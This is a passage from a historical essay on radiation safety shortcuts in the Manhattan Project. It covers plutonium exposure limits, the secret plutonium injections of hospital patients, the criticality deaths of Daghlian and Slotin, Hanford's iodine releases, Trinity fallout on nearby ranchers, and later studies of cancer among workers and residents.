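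His first results came within weeks. Rats absorbed almost no plutonium by mouth, but they retained a great deal in their lungs, and what reached the blood went mainly to the skeleton. Experiments in Chicago that spring tested how much plutonium would kill mice, rats, rabbits and dogs. The scientists were alarmed to find that much of the plutonium settled in the liver and that the animals excreted very little of it. But by the end of 1945 few experiments had run for more than six or seven months, so nobody could say much about cancer.

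The evidence against the factor of fifty came from the same animals. In amounts large enough to kill within 30 days, plutonium and radium were about equally toxic. At lower doses, plutonium was less toxic, typically by a factor of about four. Radium spread through the hard part of the bone, while plutonium stayed on the surfaces next to the marrow, where the body makes blood cells.

A conference in Chicago in May 1945 failed to agree on a new plutonium limit. Wright Langham, a Los Alamos biochemist, then urged the project to adopt 1 microgram, which he called arbitrary and probably much too low, and to take people off plutonium work when they reached it. Besides protecting workers, he wrote, this would deal with "the medico-legal aspect". The project's medical office adopted the figure in late June, about three weeks before Trinity. Hanford, which handled plutonium by remote control, chose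 0.5 microgram.

The fivefold tightening of the limit at the busiest point of the program is evidence that deadlines did not always override safety. A later change is harder to interpret. In September 1949 a conference at Chalk River in Canada recommended a limit of 0.1 microgram, after new experiments suggested that plutonium was fifteen times as damaging as radium for the same injected radioactivity. According to Moss and Eckhardt, that limit would have seriously delayed the plutonium work at Los Alamos, in the same month that Truman announced the Soviet bomb. Austin Brues, who had presented the experiments, then pointed out that rodents retain more of the injected plutonium than of the radium, and that people retain more of the gas from decaying radium than rodents do. These corrections justified a limit about six times higher, and early in 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission settled on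 0.5 microgram. The corrections were reasonable, and international specialists chose 0.6 microgram the following year, but scientists might not have looked for them so promptly if the lower limit had been convenient.

### What the doctors could stop

Robert Stone, a radiologist, ran the Health Division that the project set up in Chicago in July 1942. His staff recommended safeguards to the other sites, and a section of the Chicago laboratory built instruments to monitor exposure. By November 1943 Stafford Warren, a radiologist from the University of Rochester, was medical director of the whole project and a colonel in the Army. Each site had its own health group. Louis Hempelmann, who was 29 when he arrived in March 1943, led the one at Los Alamos.

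The planners told Hempelmann to expect fifty or sixty men at risk from radiation, with hazards no worse than those around a cyclotron. Two months later, a committee appointed by Groves assigned Los Alamos the final purification of plutonium and its conversion to metal. The chemistry and metallurgy division grew from about twenty people to about four hundred by 1945. Much of their work was with dry compounds, which produced dust they could inhale.

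Oppenheimer had meant to rely on other sites for health research, but by the summer of 1944 he and Hempelmann couldn't always get the information they wanted. People were handling plutonium with no means of measuring how much they had absorbed. When Hempelmann proposed a program to detect plutonium in the body, Oppenheimer approved it with a staff of "fewer than ten people" because of the laboratory's other urgent problems. The project was more generous with research on production, even allowing for the fact that building a plant is a far bigger job than testing urine. Smyth's official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, says that the project's scientists investigated possible causes of failure at the plutonium plant even when serious trouble was very unlikely, and that much of this work would never be used.

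In March 1945 Oppenheimer complained to Warren that the hazards at Los Alamos were probably much more serious than anywhere else in the project, and asked for more of the medical program's attention. He had limited his own health staff, and had little choice but to seek help from another branch if he wanted to avoid slowing work on the bomb.

Once a measurement showed that a worker was overexposed, Hempelmann could advise a division leader to take them off plutonium, but he couldn't stop the work that was exposing them. In July 1945, five people at Los Alamos stopped working with plutonium because their tests put them at or above 1 microgram. In June he had written that exposures in the group recovering plutonium from waste seemed to be "getting completely out of hand". The laboratory halted its plutonium research only when the war ended in August, and resumed it in a new building that it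 fully occupied by November. After that, very few people had significant exposures, probably more because of the better building than because of any limit.

### Handling and measuring plutonium at Los Alamos

The first milligrams of reactor-made plutonium reached Los Alamos in January 1944. In March the laboratory adopted the precautions that Chicago had introduced, including filter masks, rubber gloves, outer clothing, washable floors and a ban on eating at the bench. By the end of August it had received 51 grams and used them in more than 2,500 experiments. About 15 grams had been lost, some of it into the structure of Building D, where the chemists worked, and their division leader called this a definite hazard to health.

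The quickest test for inhaled dust was a nose swipe. A technician turned a moist strip of filter paper inside each nostril, dried it and counted the alpha particles. A hundred counts a minute meant that the worker had probably breathed in plutonium. In May 1944 Ted Magel, who was making some of the first plutonium metal, had a count of 11,372, apparently after lifting a crucible lid without first putting on his respirator. The safety committee told him to follow the rules, and he went on working with plutonium until he left that August.

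Doctors needed urine samples to estimate how much plutonium had entered a worker's blood, because a nose swipe couldn't show this and a dirty finger could spoil it. Rats and other animals seemed to excrete about 0.01 percent of their plutonium each day after an early surge. At that rate, a person holding 1 microgram would pass 0.1 nanogram a day, which would give off about 14 alpha particles a minute, and a counter that detected half of them would register 7 a minute. Chemists had to find that trace in about a liter of urine without letting in any laboratory dust.

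On 1 August 1944, plutonium solution burst out of a tube as Don Mastick, a young chemist, was opening it, and he tasted acid in his mouth. Hempelmann pumped out his stomach. Mastick had absorbed very little, but the laboratory had no reliable way to tell at the time. He was moved temporarily to the team trying to develop a test.

By February 1945, the Manhattan Project had a urine test for plutonium. Samples that workers collected at home averaged 20 counts a minute. The average was 2.2 for similar workers who spent 48 hours away from the plant, showered, and gave samples in a clean hospital room while wearing cotton gloves. Most of the plutonium in the home samples had come from workers' skin and clothes.

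For about a year, people at Los Alamos worked under a plutonium limit that nobody could enforce. This was a clear safety shortcut, since the doctors knew they needed the test and the work went ahead without it. The chemists had to invent the method, which more money could only partly speed up, and waiting for it would have delayed the bomb. The test also helped production. Without a measurement, a cautious doctor would have had to take a skilled chemist off urgent work on suspicion alone, and the laboratory felt it could no longer make such decisions by guesswork.

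### Eighteen patients

The urine test still depended on an excretion rate of 0.01 percent, which came from animals. Rates varied up to fivefold between rodents, so an estimate for a worker could be wrong by a similar amount. In March 1945 Hempelmann and his colleagues asked the medical office to arrange for a hospital patient to receive a known quantity of plutonium. Many people at Los Alamos were working seven days a week to be ready for a test in July, and Moss and Eckhardt say there was no time for another series of animal experiments.

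Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors injected eighteen patients with plutonium at hospitals in Oak Ridge, Chicago, San Francisco and Rochester, New York. The first was Ebb Cade, a cement worker in his early fifties, who was in the Army hospital at Oak Ridge with broken bones after a car accident. He received 4.7 micrograms on 10 April. Doctors took bone samples during an operation on his knee and later tested fifteen of his teeth, which they had removed for decay.

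Most of the others had serious illnesses. The planners wanted people unlikely to live another ten years, because cancer from the plutonium would take about that long to appear. Seven of the patients nevertheless lived for more than ten years. Albert Stevens, a house painter in San Francisco, received his injection in May 1945 because his doctors thought he had terminal stomach cancer. He actually had an ulcer and lived almost 21 years. His injection contained a more radioactive form of plutonium, and he built up a total effective dose of 6,400 rem, the highest of the eighteen, before dying of heart disease at 79.

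In 1995 ACHRE, a presidential committee that examined American radiation experiments, concluded that all but one of the injected patients were apparently not told that they were in an experiment that offered them no medical benefit, so they were unlikely to have consented. All the evidence suggested that none of the eleven patients who received plutonium at Rochester knew. An investigator from Chicago recalled telling patients that the substance was "not necessarily for the benefit of the patients", which the committee considered misleading because it implied that they might benefit.

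Moss and Eckhardt are more cautious. They argue that missing records don't prove that patients didn't consent, and that doctors must have given some reason for collecting a month's urine. But they also quote a December 1946 memo about planned injections in San Francisco, which would "probably be made without the knowledge of the patient". Langham later told a colleague how much it troubled him that the Rochester patients had not known. On this evidence, the committee's reading is more convincing.

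Hecker (1995), then the director of Los Alamos, cited urgency as a mitigating fact, calling the pressure for data "enormous and immediate". That applies to only three of the patients, since the other fifteen were injected with plutonium from October 1945 onward, after Japan had surrendered. By then the limit for workers was 1 microgram, but the Rochester patients received between 4.6 and 6.5 micrograms because smaller amounts would have been hard to measure in urine. Two dying patients in Chicago received 95 micrograms each, and one of the San Francisco patients was a four-year-old boy with bone cancer.

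The wartime schedule also did not prevent doctors from asking patients for consent. In late 1944, doctors at the same Rochester hospital described a study of polonium, another alpha emitter, to a group of patients and chose five of those who volunteered. ACHRE accepted that security might have required hiding the name of a secret substance, but not using people without their knowledge. The Atomic Energy Commission kept the injections secret when it took over in 1947, and ACHRE concluded that it did so out of concern about lawsuits and public reaction. In 1973, officials were still misleading survivors about the purpose of follow-up tests.

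The injections did produce useful data. About two thirds of the plutonium in the blood went to the skeleton and just under a quarter to the liver. In 1950 Langham and his colleagues combined the patients' results with those of three workers and found that the share of a dose leaving in the urine on a given day fell according to

Y = 0.20 × X^(−0.74)

where Y is the percentage excreted that day and X is the number of days since the plutonium entered the blood. The formula gives 0.20 percent on the first day, 0.016 percent on day 30 and about 0.0025 percent after a year. The wartime figure of 0.01 percent is therefore right at about two months. Applied to a single exposure a year old, it would make the body burden look about four times too small. Langham and his colleagues estimated that the body would take about 118 years to lose half its plutonium, so a worker who reached the limit could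 never go back.

ACHRE agreed that the results of the plutonium injections still help protect nuclear workers, but they did little for the people who needed answers quickly in 1945. Moss and Eckhardt attribute the lower limit set that summer to the toxicity experiments and bone studies, and the laboratory kept using 0.01 percent for years. ACHRE could not establish whether the plutonium had physically harmed any of the patients.

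### Daghlian and Slotin

Plutonium can also kill within days, through an accidental chain reaction. A small enough piece is safe because most of its neutrons escape before they can split another atom. If surrounding material reflects neutrons back, the same piece can become critical, meaning that the reaction sustains itself. Bomb designers needed to know how close a given arrangement was to criticality. At Los Alamos they found out by bringing reflecting material up to a plutonium core by hand, a little at a time, while listening to neutron counters. They worked by hand because they didn't want to delay the wartime program by building remote apparatus.

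On the night of 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was doing such an experiment with only a guard in the room when he dropped a brick of reflecting metal onto the assembly. He received about 500 rem and died 25 days later. On 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment to several colleagues. He was using a screwdriver to hold a reflecting shell slightly open over the core, and the shell slipped shut. He received roughly 2,100 rem, more than three times the dose that would kill half the people exposed to it, and died after nine days. Both estimates are uncertain, and Los Alamos National Laboratory was still revising the doses from the second accident in 1967. *Criticality and Radiation Accidents* notes that both men had helped assemble the Trinity core.

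The laboratory had a warning in February 1945, when, according to *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970*, an experiment with uranium went out of control after someone added too much reflector or used too strong a neutron source. The material swelled and blistered. Daghlian's death was a much plainer warning. The laboratory tightened its rules afterward, but hand assembly continued. Enrico Fermi is often said to have told Slotin that he would be dead within a year if he kept doing it.

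Japan had announced its surrender six days before Daghlian's accident. Slotin's accident happened nine months later, while the laboratory was preparing bombs for the Navy's tests in the Pacific. Those tests were also on a schedule, but no war depended on it. Haste explains why the experimenters first worked by hand, but not why they were still doing so in May 1946.

A likely explanation is that the method had become normal. A group can keep using a procedure that works without justifying it, but to replace it someone has to argue for the change, find the money and accept the delay. Each successful run also looks like evidence of safety, though weak evidence. If every run had a one in a hundred chance of a fatal slip, a team would still have about a 60 percent chance of completing fifty runs without one. Slotin was very experienced, and that experience may have made the danger harder for him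 and his colleagues to see.

After his death, Los Alamos moved these experiments to remote control, and Oak Ridge and later Hanford put them behind shielding. A later survey, *Criticality Accidents*, covers 25 unplanned chain reactions, 12 of them in shielded or remote facilities, where the chance of injury had fallen "almost to the vanishing point". It counts two deaths in laboratory experiments, both of which these precautions would have prevented.

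### The project's safety record

The Manhattan Project counted 62 deaths and 3,879 disabling injuries between January 1943 and June 1945. It put its accident rate at about 62 percent below that of private industry, and the National Safety Council gave it an award. This was a real achievement for a rushed program that built whole towns and factories. It suggests that managers could enforce ordinary safety rules when they knew the hazard and could see the injury.

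But the period ends before Daghlian and Slotin were hurt, although two more deaths would hardly have changed the rate. More importantly, an accident rate counts only injuries that stop someone from working soon after they happen. A chemist who inhaled plutonium in Building D felt nothing and came in the next day, so the 1944 figures would not include him even if he developed cancer in 1965. They also leave out the hospital patients, who weren't employees, and anyone who lived downwind.

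### Following the workers

Finding those injuries required tracking the workers for decades. Of the people tested at Los Alamos between 1944 and 1950, 27 had measurable plutonium in their urine, and early estimates put their body burdens between 0.1 and 1.2 micrograms. All had been exposed between 1944 and 1946, but systematic study of their health did not begin until 1952. In *A Twenty-Seven Year Study of Selected Los Alamos Plutonium Workers*, Hempelmann, Richmond and Voelz followed 25 wartime workers, whose working conditions they called "extraordinarily crude". That group is far too small to establish whether plutonium raised the risk of cancer. If plutonium had doubled deaths from a cancer that normally kills one man in fifty, it would have caused about half an additional death among the 25.

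Larger studies include people with much less exposure. *Mortality Through 1990 Among White Male Workers* (Cox-Devore, Wiggs and colleagues, 1994) looked at 15,727 men and found that their overall death rate was quite low after nearly thirty years. This is weak evidence that their work was safe, because people fit enough to hold a job usually die at a lower rate than the general population, whatever they work with. A better test is whether workers with higher doses die more often than those with lower ones.

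*Mortality among workers at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, 1943–2017* (Boice, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) made that comparison for 26,328 people hired between 1943 and 1980, of whom 60 percent had died. The laboratory had monitored 17,053 of them for radiation. Their lung doses, weighted for the greater harm done by alpha particles, averaged 28.6 milligrays (about 3 rem), and the highest was 16.8 grays. These doses are small compared with those of the Soviet plutonium workers.

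The study found little evidence that radiation had increased deaths from lung cancer or leukemia. For every 100 weighted milligrays to the lung, the estimated risk of lung cancer rose by 1 percent, within a range of a 2 percent fall to a 3 percent rise. Deaths from esophageal cancer did increase with dose, by an estimated 29 percent per 100 milligrays. But the range was 2 to 55 percent, and a study that tests many diseases can produce one such result by chance.

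Bone cancer is the more telling result, because the doctors had feared it in 1944 after comparing plutonium with radium. Among 6,499 workers with measurable plutonium in their bodies, Boice and colleagues counted seven bone cancer deaths, where about three would be expected, and the risk rose with dose. The range of uncertainty only just includes the possibility of no increase. If the excess is real, it amounts to about four deaths over more than seventy years. The workers include people hired long after the war as well as the crews of 1944 and 1945, so the figure can't show how many of those deaths came from the rush to build the first bomb.

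## Public exposure from Hanford and the Trinity test

Workers at Los Alamos had doctors, nose swipes and eventually a urine test. Families near the plants and the test site had none of these, and because the work was secret, nobody told them they were at risk of exposure. At Hanford, managers processed fuel before its most troublesome radioactive gas had decayed. In New Mexico, the Army fired the first bomb on a day its own meteorologist had not recommended, after deciding not to warn people on nearby ranches.

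### Why used fuel has to cool

Used reactor fuel contains iodine-131, a fission product with a half-life of 8.04 days, according to the National Academies' *Hanford Site History*. When workers dissolve the fuel to extract plutonium, some of the iodine escapes as gas through the ventilation stack. The wind carries it to pastures, cows eat the grass, and people drink the milk. The thyroid collects iodine, so most of the dose goes to a few grams of tissue in the neck. Children get the highest doses because they drink a lot of milk and have small thyroids.

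The simplest protection is to leave the fuel under water before dissolving it. With a half-life of 8 days, the share of iodine left after t days is

share left = 2^(−t/8)

| Days of cooling | Share of iodine-131 left | Left from 1 million curies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65 percent | 650,000 curies |
| 30 | 7.4 percent | 74,000 curies |
| 90 | 0.04 percent | 410 curies |
| 180 | 0.00002 percent | 0.2 curies |

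Fuel that has cooled for 30 days therefore contains about 180 times as much iodine as fuel that has cooled for 90. Storing the fuel for the extra 60 days achieves this reduction without a filter.

### Hanford's production releases

Hanford began separating plutonium in December 1944. According to the National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions*, the plant processed fuel after "only a few days of cooling" in its first few years because the plutonium was urgently needed, and the short cooling was the main reason for the large early releases. The plant later extended the cooling time to about six months.

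A wait of a few days can hardly have been typical. A reactor running at 250 megawatts, the design power of Hanford's first reactors, holds roughly 6 million curies of iodine-131 after several weeks. About 4 million would remain five days after shutdown, and Hanford repeatedly emptied and refilled three such reactors. If waits that short had been routine, the releases would have been far larger than the records indicate, even if much of the iodine had stayed in the liquid. Most batches probably waited for weeks, which was still much too short.

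The best estimate of the releases comes from the Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction Project. In *Iodine-131 Releases from the Hanford Site, 1944 through 1947*, Heeb (1993) reconstructed the daily operation of the two separation plants and tracked the iodine in each load of fuel from the reactor to the dissolving tank. He then used a statistical model to estimate a range of possible hourly releases from uncertain records. The project needed hourly figures because who was exposed depended on the wind at the time of each release.

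The National Academies' *Objectives and Goals of HEDR* gives Heeb's total for airborne iodine releases from 1944 to 1947 as 685,000 curies. The committee that reviewed his work was impressed, partly because the plant's records of reactor power, fuel loading and cooling times were so complete. The project estimated all of Hanford's airborne iodine releases at about 740,000 curies, according to ATSDR's *More About the Hanford I-131 Releases*, so about 93 percent came out in those first years. The full total is nearly 50,000 times the 15 curies that *CD Summary*, a health newsletter from Oregon, gives for the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979.

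The wartime case for hurrying was real. Los Alamos had enough plutonium for the Trinity bomb by about the end of June 1945. If every batch had cooled for another 60 days, Los Alamos would have had to wait until late August, after Japan had announced its surrender. Someone who believed the bomb would shorten the war could have decided that having it two months sooner justified the iodine releases.

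That argument became much weaker in August 1945. Longer cooling delays plutonium deliveries once but doesn't reduce a plant's monthly output, as long as it has room to store the waiting fuel. Hanford could have accepted a single gap in deliveries after the surrender and then resumed at the same rate, but the large releases continued into 1947. The chemists understood radioactive decay, so processing the fuel early was a safety shortcut in the strict sense, although they may not have realized how much iodine would reach children through milk.

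It is harder to say how many people the iodine harmed. The Hanford Thyroid Disease Study, which finished in 2002, examined 3,440 people born near the plant in the 1940s. It found no sign that those with higher estimated doses had more thyroid disease. But those estimates depended on memories, often their mothers', of how much milk they had drunk some fifty years earlier. Errors in such memories tend to hide a modest effect, so the study is good evidence against a very large effect but weaker evidence against a small one.

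### The Green Run

On 2 and 3 December 1949, Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine. The Air Force wanted to practice finding Soviet plutonium plants from the gases they gave off, and the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb three months earlier. Operators dissolved about a ton of fuel that had cooled for only 16 days and still had a quarter of its iodine-131. People at the plant called such fuel green, so the experiment became known as the Green Run.

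Estimates of the iodine released in the Green Run range from about 5,500 to 12,000 curies. The government kept the experiment secret until 1986, and it has since become better known than the production releases, but even the highest estimate is less than 2 percent of Hanford's total iodine release. In 1945 managers cut the cooling time to get plutonium sooner and tolerated the extra iodine, whereas in the Green Run the Air Force wanted the radioactive gas itself. The experiment shows how rivalry could lead officials to expose the public without telling them, but it was not a shortcut taken to save time.

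### Choosing a date for Trinity

The test team first planned to fire the Trinity bomb on 4 July 1945. In mid-June Oppenheimer moved the test to some time between 13 and 23 July. Jack Hubbard, the meteorologist, asked each group of experimenters what weather it needed and compared the answers with his forecasts. According to Atomic Archive's *Countdown*, he recommended 18–19 or 20–21 July, with 12–14 July as his second choice, and mentioned 16 July only as a possibility.

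Groves wanted the test on 14 July, before the Potsdam Conference, while the test team held out for 17 July. CDC's *The Trinity Test*, a study of the Los Alamos records, recounts that Oppenheimer told Groves on 7 July that the 16th was the earliest possible date, because some of the bomb's parts would not be ready sooner. So the team chose the 16th, although Maag and Rohrer note that the forecast was better for the 18th and 19th.

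To help keep the test secret, the planners scheduled it for 4 a.m., when most people nearby would be asleep and might not see the flash. But thunderstorms came on the night of the 15th, and rain could bring down the fallout in a concentrated patch. According to Carr, the storm might heavily contaminate the surrounding area if the team fired on time, but if it waited a day or more, Truman would start negotiating without the result. Groves and Oppenheimer delayed the test by an hour and a half, which meant that more people would be awake to see the explosion.

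The rain stopped at 4 a.m., and Hubbard forecast that conditions at 5:30 would be "possible but not ideal". Bainbridge, the physicist in charge of the test, consulted Hubbard, Oppenheimer and Groves's deputy, any of whom could have stopped it by objecting. They took the danger from rain seriously that night, but only within a schedule already set for diplomatic reasons.

Nobody can show that waiting until the 18th would have spared the ranches, since the wind would have carried the cloud over someone's land on any day. But it rained again on the evening of the 16th, and many ranchers drank rainwater collected from their roofs.

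### The late warning about fallout

Groves later recalled that Joseph Hirschfelder, a Los Alamos physicist, first raised fallout as a serious problem only six months before the test. The Army had chosen the site the previous summer. The nearest homes to the north and west were at least 12 miles away, and the nearest towns 27 to 30 miles. Those distances were reasonable protection against a blast but not against a radioactive cloud. After the test, Groves concluded that a future site should have no one living within at least 150 miles.

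In mid-June 1945 Hirschfelder and a colleague, John Magee, wrote to Bainbridge about the danger of radioactive material falling from the cloud. CDC calls the new calculations sobering, although some people at Los Alamos thought their assumptions were too pessimistic. Oppenheimer made his forecast of no measurable exposure off the site at about the same time, which put him on one side of this dispute.

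Hempelmann considered a bad case in which dust from the crater rose to 10,000 feet and fell at a normal rate, and estimated that a town 30 miles away might receive 7 roentgens an hour. Hubbard replied that the winds and the layers of air above the site would carry the cloud past the towns and keep the dust in the air. That depended on the right weather, and the planners then had little freedom to wait for it.

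The expected yield was also too low. As late as 10 July, the most probable yield was estimated at 4,000 tons of TNT, and the safety provisions covered yields up to 20,000 tons. The official figure is now 21,000 tons, and Carr cites a newer Los Alamos estimate of 24,800 tons, plus or minus 2,000, so the explosion probably exceeded the upper limit used for safety planning.

The warning led to more preparation. Army intelligence agents searched the countryside to map everyone living within 40 miles. The base camp could house 450 people if the evacuation detachment had to move them. Hempelmann remembered "feverish activity" to make the monitoring plan flexible enough for any wind.

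But Groves refused to tell ranchers and townspeople in advance, because an explanation might have reached Japan and he thought the danger modest in the right weather. He also worried about lawsuits. When he was briefed on the test in April, his first questions were about legal matters. The project's claims officer later wanted the monitors to write and sign their notes by hand so that the notes could serve as evidence. Hempelmann passed this instruction to Joseph Hoffman, who led the monitoring outside the site, and Hoffman learned that he would be the chief witness if anyone sued.

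### When to move people

Bainbridge pressed the doctors to name a safe exposure for people who had no part in the test. Hempelmann and his colleague James Nolan assured him that 68 roentgens over two weeks would cause no permanent injury and probably not even radiation sickness. Stafford Warren said he would begin to worry at 10 roentgens an hour. On 14 July the doctors settled on upper limits of 75 roentgens over two weeks and a peak of 15 roentgens an hour.

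The limit for ranchers was more than fifty times the tolerance dose, which was 0.1 roentgen a day, or 1.4 roentgens over two weeks. It was also fifteen times the 5 roentgens advised for test workers. A threshold for evacuation can reasonably be higher than an everyday limit, because moving people has its own dangers. But the doctors were trying to prevent immediate injury and gave little thought to cancers that might appear decades later.

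The two limits didn't fit together either. The dose rate from fallout falls roughly in proportion to t^(−1.2), where t is the time since the explosion. Suppose the rate peaks at 15 roentgens an hour three hours after the explosion. The total for someone who then stays outdoors until the end of the two weeks, 336 hours after the explosion, is

5 × 15 × 3 × [1 − (336/3)^(−0.2)] ≈ 137 roentgens

That is nearly twice the two-week limit. The walls of an adobe house would have stopped about 46 percent of the radiation, reducing the dose to about 74 roentgens for someone who never went outside, but ranchers in July spent most of the day outdoors.

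### The morning of 16 July

Light surface winds from the southeast led the team to expect the cloud to go northwest. The evacuation detachment and Hoffman's largest group of monitors were waiting on that side, but most of the fallout went northeast. Hoffman's teams, which had been placed in several towns, drove after it with instruments that picked up contamination themselves and radios that soon went out of range. CDC compiled their readings:

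| Time | Place | Roentgens an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8:30 a.m. | Canyon about 20 miles northeast of the explosion | about 20 |
| 8:49 a.m. | Bingham | 3.3 |
| 8:49 a.m. | Adobe, 4 miles east of Bingham | 6.5 |
| 9:05 a.m. | Near the canyon | 15 |
| 10:30 a.m. | White Store | 3 |
| 1:30 p.m. | The same canyon | 6 |

Magee, who had helped write the June warning, reported the highest reading, from a place the monitors named Hot Canyon. The readings there fit the decay rule well, which predicts that a rate of 20 three hours after the explosion will fall to about 6 by the eighth hour.

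Only Hoffman was authorized to order an evacuation. He projected that doses in the area might approach the limit and sent a courier to the base camp with the figure of 90 percent of tolerance. Carr reports that Hoffman didn't order people to leave because the high readings were in places thought to be uninhabited. The Army had already dismissed the evacuation detachment, at 1 p.m., when a radiation recorder in the town of Carrizozo went off its scale later that afternoon. Officials again considered moving people, but the level turned out to be very low, about 0.0015 roentgen an hour.

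Before the Trinity test, the Army prepared a press release saying that an ammunition dump had exploded. It prepared another, in case it had to evacuate anyone, adding that the dump contained gas shells. An officer sat in the Associated Press office in Albuquerque to stop alarming stories. According to the CDC, the statement the Army released mentioned gas shells and said that a few civilians might have to leave their homes temporarily. The Army could therefore have evacuated people without revealing the bomb, though secrecy made it reluctant to use this cover story.

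### The family near Hot Canyon

People lived in Hot Canyon. On 17 July Hempelmann and another project doctor, Hymer Friedell, went to investigate the high readings and found an adobe house about a mile from the worst spot. The Ratliffs, an elderly couple, lived there with their young grandson. The Army's search had missed them, so their ranch was not on the monitors' maps. The doctors later found a second ranch that the Army had also missed.

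The doctors decided that the radiation at the Ratliffs' house was by then too low to justify a hasty evacuation. They had no reading from the first day, when the dose rate had been highest. Maag and Rohrer give an estimated peak of about 7 roentgens an hour at an occupied ranch house in the canyon area, less than half the limit. Los Alamos scientists put the family's dose at 47 roentgens in the first two weeks, about 33 times the tolerance dose. Hempelmann separately estimated 49.4 roentgens over six weeks.

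Carr stresses that this was well below the limit of 75. CDC emphasizes that monitors measured and projected levels above the limits, but nobody was evacuated. Both are right because they describe different places. The canyon exceeded the limit on dose rate, and someone who stayed outdoors there for two weeks would have received about 100 roentgens at chest height. The nearby house probably stayed within both limits. But the officials who sent the soldiers home didn't know the house existed, so they never judged whether it was within the limits, and the Ratliffs stayed below the limit by luck.

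The estimates also count only gamma rays from outside the body. Mr. Ratliff said that the ground and fence posts looked frosted for several days. The family drank from a cistern fed by their tin roof, and the doctors recognized that rain on the evening of the 16th had washed radioactive material into it. Nobody is known to have told the family to stop drinking the water, and they went on living in the fallout zone.

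The clearest injuries were to animals. The Ratliffs' house dogs developed raw, bleeding paws. Cattle lost patches of hair, which grew back discolored, and the Army bought 75 of the animals. One estimate put the dose to the cattle's skin at about 20,000 roentgens, mostly from beta particles, which burn the skin but don't reach far into the body. People who wore clothes and washed would have received a much lower skin dose.

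Over the next two years, project doctors and Army agents visited the Ratliffs at least seven times under various pretexts to see whether they looked ill. They kept the real reason secret even after the government had announced what Trinity was. Hempelmann acknowledged in 1986 that a few people had probably been overexposed, but said neither side could prove it. "So we just assumed we got away with it," he said.

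The war is partly to blame for the original lack of warning, but not for the continuing silence, because after August 1945 telling a family to change its drinking water would not have endangered any military secret.

### Later estimates of dose and cancer

The CDC's study was part of the Los Alamos Historical Document Retrieval and Assessment project, or LAHDRA. Its researchers went through laboratory archives and interviewed residents and historians about how local people had lived. Almost every ranch had a dairy cow, and families grew vegetables and collected rainwater. The researchers concluded that every assessment of public exposure published up to then was incomplete, because none included the radioactive material people had breathed in, eaten and drunk.

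The Trinity bomb scattered an estimated 4.8 kilograms of plutonium, since its yield of 21,000 tons of TNT required about 1.2 of its 6 kilograms to split. The monitors' instruments were not sensitive enough to measure this plutonium properly in the environment. LAHDRA concluded that internal radiation doses could have posed significant health risks for some residents, but it didn't estimate those doses or the number of cancers.

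The National Cancer Institute (NCI) tried to estimate the cancer risk from Trinity fallout in six papers published in 2020. Its researchers reconstructed the fallout across New Mexico from old measurements, used interviews about 1940s diets to estimate how much radioactive material people had taken in, and calculated doses to individual organs. They then used standard figures for cancer risk per unit of dose to estimate the risk to about 580,000 residents.

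The National Cancer Institute (NCI) projected that fallout from the Trinity test would cause between 210 and 460 solid cancers from 1945 to 2034, not counting thyroid cancer and the common skin cancers. About 183,000 such cancers would have occurred without the test. The NCI also projected that the fallout would cause between 80 and 530 thyroid cancers and at most about 10 leukemias. In the five counties with the most fallout, Trinity may account for 17 to 58 percent of thyroid cancers among the people exposed.

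These figures are model estimates, not counts of patients. Carr quotes the NCI's warning that "no firm estimates can be established" because the doses and the number of cancers are so uncertain. Still, the NCI study addresses much of LAHDRA's complaint by including doses from food, water and air. It supports LAHDRA's view that doses inside the body mattered, especially for the thyroid, but suggests that Trinity caused only a small share of New Mexico's cancers. However, a state average is of little use for judging the effect on a family like the Ratliffs.

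*Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests* (Philippe, Alzner and colleagues, 2023) estimates how far the fallout traveled. The researchers combined government test data with reconstructed weather data and used a computer model to follow the particles for ten days after each of 94 explosions. They found that Trinity's fallout reached 46 states. Because weather records from 1945 are sparse, they ran the model with a range of plausible conditions, and the broad pattern stayed the same.

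Some physical evidence supports the model's estimates. In the fall of 1945, Kodak found spots on its film and traced them to cardboard packaging from an Indiana mill, which had used river water contaminated by Trinity fallout. The model also agreed well with the NCI's earlier county estimates of iodine-131 for tests on towers or at ground level. Trinity was a tower test, so this agreement gives some confidence in the model's map of its fallout.

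The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Philippe and colleagues mapped where radioactive material landed, and instruments can detect amounts that add very little to anyone's risk. The NCI estimated cancers only among New Mexico residents. If fallout caused additional cancers in other states, the NCI's total omits them, and no health study could detect them because the risk is spread thinly over many millions of people.

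### Compensation for New Mexico

Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in 1990. It offered $50,000 to people who developed certain cancers after living in listed parts of Nevada, Utah and Arizona during the later tests in Nevada. It also covered on-site test participants and uranium miners, including many in New Mexico. It did not cover residents downwind of Trinity. The program stopped taking new claims in June 2024, when the law expired.

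President Donald Trump signed a tax and spending law on 4 July 2025 that revived the program and extended it to all of New Mexico. People can now claim $100,000 if they lived in the state for at least a year between 24 September 1944 and 6 November 1962 and later developed one of the listed cancers. Close relatives can claim for someone who has died. The deadline for claims is 31 December 2027. The law does not cover people who lived downwind of Hanford.

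A claimant does not have to prove that fallout caused the cancer. If the NCI's estimates are roughly right, most people who qualify would have become ill anyway, and some of them moved to New Mexico years after the test. But a stricter rule would require evidence of individual doses, and in most cases there is none because the government did not measure what people had taken into their bodies in 1945. Under the new law, that lack of evidence no longer counts against survivors, although many of the people closest to the explosion died before it passed.

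## The first Soviet plutonium and the workers who made it

At the Soviet plutonium plant now called Mayak, in the southern Urals, doctors diagnosed radiation injuries in more than 2,000 workers, whereas radiation injured only a few of the people who built the American bomb. In Mayak's most dangerous section, most workers exceeded the plant's own dose limit. The plant had a reactor, a radiochemical plant for reprocessing the fuel, and a metallurgical plant that made the plutonium into metal for the bomb.

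### Building the plant

Kosenko (2010), a physician who treated people exposed to Mayak's radiation, describes the construction in *Where Radiobiology Began in Russia*, relying heavily on memoirs published after 1990. Work on the closed city began late in 1945 and on the plant in 1946. Builders lived in tents and dugouts, and dug the first reactor's foundation mainly with picks and shovels. By October 1947 about 42,000 people were working there, including army construction units, prisoners and interned Germans. Prisoners did the hardest work in return for a promise of early release. Cochran and colleagues cite a report that 70,000 inmates of 12 labor camps took part, though this may be a total over several years.

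In July 1949 the government ordered officials to send many of the former prisoners to remote settlements by 15 August, two weeks before the bomb test, and to keep them apart from other workers. According to Kosenko, nobody knows what became of them or whether radiation had harmed them.

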